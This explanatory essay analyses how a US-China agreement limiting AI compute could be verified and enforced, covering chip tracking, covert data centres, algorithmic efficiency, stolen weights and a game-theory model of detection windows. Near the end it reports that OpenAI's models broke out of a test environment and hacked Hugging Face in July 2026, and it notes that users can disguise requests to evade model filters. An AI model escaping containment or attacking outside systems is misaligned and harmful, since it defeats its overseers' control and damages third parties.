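An alternative to searching for sites is to trace the chips. A search can find a site without revealing what is there, while sales records can show that 50,000 chips are missing but not where they are.

Searches also get harder as dangerous AI needs less compute, while tracking new chips stays fairly effective. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach those sites afterwards.

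Ownership records also give a rough upper limit on how many chips a hidden site could contain. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The limit could be too low, because knowing that a company owns a chip doesn't establish which building it is in, and a government could take over a well-known company's chips.

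Plan A's supporters are more optimistic about finding sites. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan assumes that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments can declare. *Introducing Plan A* argues that sites that use as much electricity as a power plant produces are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could accept both points, because their concern is the remaining 1%. In 2029 that would be 2 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 200 sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot.

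Most of the eight proposals both track chips and search for hidden sites. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance, but two have no method of finding hidden sites, so they would depend entirely on the accuracy of the first declarations. Tracking is clearly the better approach for chips made after an agreement starts. It is much weaker for chips already in China, because many are smuggled or come from Huawei, so searching for sites is still necessary.

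### Training spread over many small sites

So far, a large training run has usually needed its chips close together, which makes a frontier project hard to hide. Developers have commercial reasons to get better at training across distant data centres, such as the difficulty of getting enough power at one site. If they succeed at large scale, inspectors can no longer assume that a large undeclared project needs a large building.

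More efficient chips make this worse. At one kilowatt per H100, a site at the 10 MW limit holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. With chips like those in Colossus 2, it holds about 16,000, and by 2029 it would hold about 38,000 if efficiency keeps improving at the current rate. The assumed project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would then fit in about 13 sites of that size, down from 50.

But every extra site is another chance to make a mistake. If a project had 50 sites and inspectors had only a 5% chance of finding each one, the chance that they would find at least one is:

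1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This assumes that the sites' chances of discovery are unrelated, which overstates the inspectors' chance of finding at least one. If all 50 looked like the same kind of ordinary warehouse, a search that missed one would probably miss the others. But more people would know about the sites, since each needs its own technicians and guards. The chips would also have to send some of their training data over long-distance links, where an intelligence agency is more likely to notice it than inside a single building.

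Finding one of the 50 sites would prove that the government had cheated, but that site would hold only 2% of the project's chips. Training could continue at the other 49 while the two governments argued about the discovery.

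## What a hidden project could achieve

If the other 49 sites stay hidden, the danger depends on how quickly half a million chips can improve AI while everyone else keeps to the limits. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert project under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The group calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

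### A ratio of 200 to 1

The group expects slow progress because it considers compute a key driver of AI research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a team member gave the simple version of the argument. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents expected at the start of 2029 would be doing AI research and development:

100,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 200

A reader of the story was baffled that the covert project would take 14 years to do one year's work, especially if it had access to everyone else's published research. In the story, an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence in 2031 and the deal takes full effect in early 2030, but the covert project seems to need until about 2044.

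If speed were proportional to compute, it would take 200 years. The dates give 14 years, which is close to the square root of 200. They therefore fit a rule that speed grows with the square root of compute, so a project with a hundredth of the compute works at a tenth of the speed. This rule is fitted to one reader's dates and isn't the group's own model, but it shows how much depends on the size of the project.

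| Hidden H100-equivalents | Ratio to permitted research | Years needed, if speed is proportional to compute | Years needed, by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the story) | 200 to 1 | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million (median diversion, before detection) | 67 to 1 | 67 | 8 |
| 2.8 million (top of the group's range) | 36 to 1 | 36 | 6 |

By the square-root rule, a project with 1.5 million chips would reach superintelligence around 2038, two years before control passes to aligned AI under Plan A. Only the smaller project therefore leaves a comfortable margin. But the table assumes that the chips keep working. Another reader thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace them would have few left by the mid-2030s.

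In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo concedes that a covert project could achieve a great deal over decades, though not in a couple of years. He argues that if so little compute could produce superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in a few months, so the present race should worry people more than a hidden project.

That is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal is safe. The legal projects could go faster only if the rules allowed it. In Plan A they barely advance between 2035 and 2040, while the people running the hidden project have no reason to stop.

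How much an advantage is worth also depends on what everyone else has. A member of the group argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where many companies have excellent AI, but might gain a lot if governments had dismantled the chip industry. By 2040 it could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The reader who had proposed dismantling the industry disagreed, arguing that a smarter hidden AI could take over some of the huge existing data centres and robot factories under Plan A, while in a poorer world it would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice. The reader seems right about military power, but not about how soon the project would have the AI.

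### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

A hidden project of this size could easily train models as good as those of 2026. At 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so the largest run of that year would take:

(1.3 × 10²⁷) ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days

If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year for two more years before a deal, the hidden project would need about two years and seven months to repeat one. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to a third each year, and one more year of progress at that rate would shorten the same run to about ten months.

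*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that better algorithms help frontier developers more than small ones, which contradicts the last step's assumption that everyone benefits equally. Frontier developers have gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while small developers have gained at a rate much closer to that of hardware improvement. Much of the gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Further gains came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one.

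*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much this matters. Economists usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

If capability (C) is the quality of the algorithms (A) multiplied by compute (T), then with T fixed at 10, raising A from 10 to 20 doubles C from 100 to 200. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so C is in effect the smaller of A and T. Raising A from 10 to 20 then achieves nothing until the developer gets more chips. The truth presumably lies between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes the same gain at every scale.

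Scale dependence might only delay a small developer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with limited budgets and finds that they eventually catch up if the field shares some of its progress, even if improvements favour large training runs. Secrecy slows them down. But the model also assumes that everyone gets better hardware over time, and a covert project cut off from new chips wouldn't.

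### The cost of finding a better algorithm

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute in the experiments that each original paper reported and found that half of the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring.

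Some discoveries need many chips but hardly any FLOP. One is ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips. Its developers needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s to test it, but they didn't have to train a full model.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the compute used per algorithmic discovery, excluding discoveries that need almost none, grows about 2.5-fold a year, and on current trends the median discovery in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A project with 500,000 H100s could still run 500 experiments of that size at once.

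These figures understate how much compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies such as OpenAI discovered and kept to themselves. But people with few chips would waste less compute, as Chinese developers already do. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan described how the chip shortage had pushed these developers towards more efficient algorithms and better engineering.

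Unlike Barnett, Gundlach and colleagues think a compute limit could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Coming up with an idea often takes little compute, but establishing that it works in a frontier model takes far more, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A few academics with eight chips could not run the larger tests, but a state project with half a million chips could test its ideas at roughly the scale of 2026's largest models. The need for large-scale testing is therefore much less reassuring about a state project, which is Plan A's main concern.

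Public evidence also doesn't make clear how tightly compute limits frontier research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, notes that studies of automated AI research reach different conclusions about this.

### Stolen weights

A project that stole a finished model's weights could skip the training run. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security staff at leading AI companies have told him that China has probably already penetrated their systems and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it".

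The stolen model could then work for the project. At the speed assumed earlier for a data centre serving customers, 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a tenth of the project's chips would produce 100 million tokens a second. If one AI researcher works at 100 tokens a second, that is a million of them:

50,000 × 2,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000,000

The AI researchers would have only 450,000 chips left for all their experiments, so most of them might spend their time waiting for chips. But the project would no longer need to recruit many scarce human experts, any of whom might reveal it.

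This makes the starting date of a deal important. A covert project needs experts and chips until AI can do most AI research, after which it needs only chips and a capable model. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. AI agents already do much of the programming at leading companies, so that point can't be far away.

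Plan A would keep the best models in guarded data centres. Even the companies' own researchers couldn't see the weights, network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. These measures should stop an ordinary thief, but they are less convincing when the government running the covert project also controls the building. Beijing wouldn't have to break into OpenAI if it could order DeepSeek to hand over an equally good model, and American inspectors would have to notice the transfer in a Chinese data centre.

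Nothing can be done about weights that developers have already published. One reader objected that a newly published technique might make an existing open model dangerous. If the technique needed little compute, neither guards nor chip limits would prevent this.

### The possibility of a far more efficient method

A commenter on the announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm so efficient that AI could become superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then do little more than delay it. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. But that figure describes past discoveries, and the commenter is worried about a new kind of discovery.

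The human brain is some evidence that such a method exists. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* put the brain's computing power at one petaFLOP per second. An H100 has about two, so by that estimate the hidden project's 500,000 chips have the computing power of about a million brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, though, and developers can know that the brain learns efficiently without knowing how to build a machine that does.

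A chip limit could also fail without any breakthrough. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after six and a half years, training a model as good as the largest of 2026 would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's ban. After just under 11 years, it would take less than 10²² FLOP and would not be monitored. But Gundlach's results suggest that efficiency would improve more slowly for small runs, and a cap on large runs would make it harder to discover more efficient methods.

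*Introducing Plan A* accepts that the limit will fail eventually. Once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, two countries that don't trust each other can't have a deal, because either could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping all progress toward that point might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Alexander proposes finishing the work on alignment first, within a few decades at most.

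The dispute is partly about how long chip limits would remain effective. If most AI gains require large-scale computing, the limits could work for decades, but otherwise they might work for only a few years, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

### Publishing research or restricting it

Covert projects can get ideas far more easily than chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants permitted AI to improve mainly through more compute, with regulators holding back new algorithms. It also proposes requiring companies to publish their algorithms, which seems to work against this aim.

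Kokotajlo defends the rule that companies must publish their research logs as they work by comparing it with government audits. If auditors visited once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could all check published logs.

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes how far the AI industry is from full openness. Its author works at METR, which evaluates AI models. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and they could redact what it learned. For three weeks, one employee testing a company's safeguards from the inside could not tell his own manager how the work was going. Openness would end these restrictions, but the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets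 and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which is otherwise critical of Plan A, supports broad public knowledge of how AI training works.

Publication should also discourage companies from investing in algorithms that their rivals could copy immediately. This effect is probably weak, because companies still gain from being first and good researchers like to publish. One of Plan A's authors has reportedly conceded that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow progress that much. In their example, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training dataset, and other companies copy the method while the overworked American regulator is still asking questions. They guessed that such a system would at best halve the pace of progress.

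The commenter who worries about a more efficient algorithm proposes restricting research instead. Researchers would need security clearances, and spreading advanced knowledge would be a serious crime. Each country would keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times. The United States has long kept military radar and nuclear weapons research secret. The commenter argues that AI progress has depended on people giving their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Kokotajlo replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he would consider them if governments were willing.

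If the mutual inspections put officials from both countries in every laboratory, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could run it in secret. The commenter accepted this and hoped mainly for delay. Secrecy could keep a dangerous method from terrorists and small companies, but not from the two governments best able to hide half a million chips. The only real protection against them is to prevent the discovery, which would require banning some of the research.

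### Verifying a ban on research

Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, using MIRI's draft treaty as its example. It leaves open exactly what research the ban should cover.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code, advance registration of research plans |
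| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks of training runs for new methods, filters for forbidden research requests |
| Spread of models and ideas | 3 | Limits on training AI to do AI research, better security for weights and algorithms |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in detecting covert projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international judge could approve searches, so that a government couldn't protect its own violators. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so.

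In declared organisations, software could read all the code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors would review large training runs for unfamiliar algorithms. A covert project might invent a method on a small hidden cluster, but it couldn't use the method on a large declared one without risking discovery. These reviews would not catch a project whose hidden cluster was large enough to train the model.

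A ban would also deter people from frontier research. Scher guesses that it would reduce the effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. A drop that large is plausible for companies and academics, who would risk prison, but a government would not threaten its own scientists with prison for working on its secret project.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly once AI can do the research, because a hidden project could run both its experiments and its AI researchers there. Some of his methods need years of development. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

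### AI that chip limits don't reach

Even if both countries declared every chip and obeyed every limit, a good deal of dangerous AI would remain legal. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. A model with a billion parameters is small enough to run on a phone. Training it on a trillion tokens would take:

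6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That training run would use less than the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval, and 16 H100s could finish it in under five days. With ten times as much data, the developer would need the inspectors' approval but would still be far below the level at which training is banned. Once the model was on millions of phones, inspectors couldn't monitor what people did with it.

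Many military systems need even less compute. Software that recognises tanks in a drone's video has to run on a processor much weaker than one H100, and a country can train it on a small cluster. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found Chinese developers offering AI products for unmanned vehicles and command systems. Of the 856 organisations it linked to China's data-centre expansion, at least 88 had documented ties to the Chinese military or defence industry, or to organisations under American sanctions. A treaty on compute might limit the largest models these organisations could train, but they could still put small ones into weapons.

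An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Counting chips does not show whether a human makes that decision, so governments would need a separate rule, such as the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control over nuclear weapons.

People also keep finding new uses for existing models by connecting them to other software, giving them better instructions or setting many copies to work together, none of which requires another large training run. Inspectors could require filters on requests to the models that MIRI's draft leaves running, but users can disguise a forbidden request, and the filters wouldn't cover copies on unmonitored chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Those models could have done it again even if every country had stopped training new ones the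 next day.

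## Whether cheating would be found in time to answer it

No inspector could find every hidden chip, but earlier arms-control treaties did not require detecting every violation. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, who negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty for the United States in the 1980s, called verification effective if his government could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By that standard, verification can miss small violations, but it fails if it uncovers a large one too late, even with good proof.

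Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspections. Daley adds that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

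### When cheating is a bad bet

A government tempted to break an agreement is choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Let C be the value of complying, T the value of a breakout that the rival fails to answer, and R the value of the open race that follows if the rival finds out in time. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when:

C ≥ (1 − p) × T + p × R

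This rearranges to:

p × (T − R) ≥ T − C

The left side is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the cheater then loses, and the right side is what a successful cheater gains. With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 2.2, so *p* has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors who would miss two breakouts in three could still deter a government that valued the outcomes this way.

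But *p* is the cheat's own estimate of the chance of being caught. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that other countries never know exactly how a violator judged its chances. Inspectors could raise that estimate by demonstrating what they can detect, but this would also show a cheat what to avoid.

### Gan's model of the response window

The payoffs in that example come from the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused frontier AI while continuing safety research. One leads and the other is six months behind. The follower then restarts in secret, and its progress has two sources:

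follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. Gan sets δ so that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down, so it needs 12 months to close a gap that represents six months of normal progress.

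The leader's response window is those 12 months, minus any time it needs to restart its own work. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips while neither country's AI improves. A follower that restarts later therefore has more compute to close the same gap, which takes it 8.61 months after one year of pause and 5.74 months after two.

Gan treats discoveries of cheating as random events that happen at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32%, the rate must satisfy:

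m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, deterring cheating requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months. Each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5. Gan assumes that each discovery per month costs 27, so either country will fund at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months.

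| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Left of the 1.5 gain after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still monitor closely enough to deter each other, but the agreement would no longer be worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs one month to restart its own programme, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and if it needs two, at month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

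There is less time to find and answer cheating when the rivals have similar amounts of compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months using only its own research. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at Gan's baseline price, but an agreement could begin at half that price.

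If the two are also equal in capability, whoever cheats is immediately ahead. Gan finds that if a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline price.

Even when monitoring is just sufficient to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% with a 12-month window would take a discovery rate of ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19 a month. Monitoring at that rate would cost 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. On these numbers, governments could justify the cost of deterring a rational cheat, but not the cost of reliably catching a reckless one.

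The record of secret nuclear sites suggests that even deterring cheating would be hard. If cheating were found as quickly as the sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria, the chance of discovery in the first year would be 18%, while deterrence in Gan's example requires 32%. Inspectors would have to find cheating at about twice the historical rate when the pause begins and three times the historical rate by month 18. An AI agreement with more intrusive inspections might achieve this, but nobody has shown that it would.

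### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence supports particular values for survival or strategic control. The dates are sensitive to these payoffs. The baseline gives each country half the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expected 60%.

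Beliefs about catastrophe matter as much. Gan's game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulated race in the same paper has an 80% risk. A government that believed the higher figure would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. At the 80% risk, cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and it ends at month 10.4. At a 28% risk, each country gains so little from pausing that the agreement lasts a few days. Cooperation is shorter in both cases than in the baseline.

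The breakout in the model may also not be decisive. Gan counts the leader as beaten once the follower's AI passes the leader's frozen AI. But in the simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts. The follower's own research is slow, equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. To justify the risk of cheating, a temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks.

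That slow follower resembles the larger hidden projects considered for Plan A, which would have about 1.5% as much compute as permitted research. Such a project would need eight years to reach superintelligence under the square-root rule. Gan's follower needs only 12 months because it is trying to close a six-month gap and can copy most of what it lacks.

The assumption about chips is easier to check. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, which is a doubling about every seven months. But in Plan A's projection, compute grows much more slowly during the plan's own pause, from 2035 to 2040. The projection, as quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, works out at between 1.26-fold and twofold growth a year.

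For countries equal in capability, which fits Plan A by 2035 better than a clear leader and follower, Gan gives a formula for the last month of cooperation. With a decisive lead of 12 months it is:

last month = (1 ÷ γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) ÷ (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

Here γ is half the monthly growth rate of compute, because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. With the payoffs and monitoring costs unchanged, the formula gives these results:

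| Growth of compute | Doubling time | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption | 6 months | 12 |
| Epoch AI's estimate since 2022 | 7 months | 14 |
| Plan A's pause, fastest | 12 months | 22 |
| Plan A's pause, slowest | 36 months | 60 |

Only the slowest growth lets the agreement last the five years that Plan A needs. If a treaty stopped compute from growing, as the production limits in MIRI's draft could, the window would not shrink.

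Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms even when regulators banned their use. Forethought warns that a cheater could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. Gan's model doesn't include this stock of unused algorithms, so it probably overstates the time available to respond to cheating under Plan A.

### What inspections give away

Gan's price for monitoring covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not the harm to a country whose secrets inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that harm the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, so no deal is possible even though both states would be better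 off without an arms race.

They trace the problem through three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This looked like guilt and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany was weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

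Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor from outside, but their chips' computations are not. Daley, who applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a US-China agreement on training runs, says an inspector might also learn things such as how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading developer organises its training. Better AI might later extract more from the same records. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying shares less, its rival remains unsure and demands more access, and the demand increases the fear.

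Daley's remedy is monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying and lets that country confirm what information was sent out. Gateways that send out only hashes are an attempt at this. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether any such system would hold up against a hostile state. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers concede that verification might leak sensitive information, but accept the risk because they think racing is worse.

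A rough allowance for lost secrets changes Gan's results a good deal. When the pause begins, each country has 0.64 of its gain left after paying for monitoring. A country that valued its exposed secrets at more than that would refuse to sign. If it valued them at 0.30, a fifth of its total gain, cooperation would end at month 12. Because the required monitoring increases as the window shrinks, exposure would probably increase too, and cooperation would end sooner.

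### Restarting, sanctions and sabotage

Deterrence also depends on what the wronged country does after it catches the other cheating. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, argue that enforcement is harder and more important than verification in a world without nuclear weapons. One question for any treaty, according to the Foreign Service Journal, is whether remedies could reverse the damage of a violation in time. The evidence may also be unclear, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists with enforcement as a challenge for any AI agreement.

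In Gan's model, the wronged country responds by resuming its own development, which it can do without convincing anyone else of its case or attacking anybody. In the baseline, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in costs and risk, so the threat is believable. But restarting escalates the race and exposes both countries to the danger they had agreed to avoid. A government could keep research teams on standby to restart without delay, but its rival might mistake these preparations for a breakout.

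Sanctions are less likely to start a war or a race. MIRI's draft provides for economic sanctions and visa bans, and Daley suggests graduated steps such as closer inspections or the loss of market access. These suit a minor or uncertain violation, for which ending the whole agreement would be out of proportion. They are a poor answer to a breakout by a government that already has the chips and needs less than a year. They could even encourage that government to hurry, since it has less reason to stop once it is under sanctions.

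Sabotage can work faster. A state might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A cyberattack has a lower risk of starting a war, but it may only cause a delay, and the target may not understand what it is supposed to stop doing. Bombing would make the demand clear, but the target is a nuclear power and likely to retaliate. Either way, the attacker has to know where the chips are, and an attack on one of many small sites would mainly warn the people running the others.

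### Destroying each other's compute

Plan A relies on a harsher threat, mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country builds its new data centres within reach of the other's army. Forethought describes a further safeguard, in which each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. Either government could then stop its rival's chips by withholding the messages.

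The threat would have to work very quickly. What Plan A's authors fear most is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI faster and faster with little human help. They estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make one about five times faster. Their scenario has compute growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would then take:

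365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033

365 ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

This estimate extends a rough rule over a 10,000-fold increase, and a shortage of something other than chips could slow progress a lot. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, inspectors who took a week to confirm a violation in 2040 would be too late. The cheating country could also copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres.

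Forethought worries most that a government would not carry out its threat to punish cheating. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also deter a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its own and join the race.

Punishing the United States would also leave China relatively weaker. In 2040 under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Destruction would spare only the chips each country had put in "cold storage" to match its position before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could rebuild, so they would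 be wrecking most of their physical economies.

Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but nobody could stop an attack based on a mistake. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that mistakes are likely because, while radar can detect a missile launch, the warning of an AI breakout might come from a panel of experts who often disagree. The critic adds that a government might destroy the compute for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending less on chips than its rival's.

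### If the deal collapses

Plan A considers an open collapse, which has a 50% chance, more dangerous than a hidden project. One author estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or gets close enough to force the others to act. The same author thinks a collapse would turn out slightly better on average than a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset its much higher probability.

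These are personal guesses, but the ranking is plausible. A hidden project has to get chips, stay secret and make progress for years, while a deal can end because a new president dislikes it. The two dangers also overlap, since discovering a hidden project is one of the likelier causes of a collapse. A government that valued the deal might overlook a small violation, which would weaken deterrence the next time.

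Forethought calls the chips built up under Plan A "dry tinder". If the deal ended and the chips weren't destroyed as promised, the countries would race with thousands of times more compute than they had when they signed, and more companies and governments would have enough to take part. China would also have nearly caught up with the United States. How bad this is depends on how dangerous a race without the deal would have been. If that race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed deal could leave the world far worse off than no deal.

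Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least to begin with. Governments would stop building AI chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. They could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to remove data centres that whole economies depended on. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to covert projects far more easily than chips do, and that developers would have less compute to spend on safer but less efficient models, such as those that reason in readable text. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

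The choice largely depends on which failure is more likely. Vast legal compute makes a hidden project of 500,000 chips relatively small, but it also shortens the time to respond and makes a collapse more violent. If Plan A is right that collapse is the greater danger, that is a reason to limit chip production much more tightly than it does.

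## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

Any of these arrangements would require both governments' signatures. The American chip controls affect how willing each government is to sign, and analysts disagree about whether the controls make an agreement more likely.

### The case that controls help

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in May that the United States could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence about being ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks. A president who feared that China was about to overtake the United States would see any pause as helping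 China. If so, export controls help preserve the lead that makes talks possible, because chips are the largest part of that lead.

With a lead, Washington could also spend a few months negotiating without falling behind, and it would have more time to respond if China cheated on a deal.

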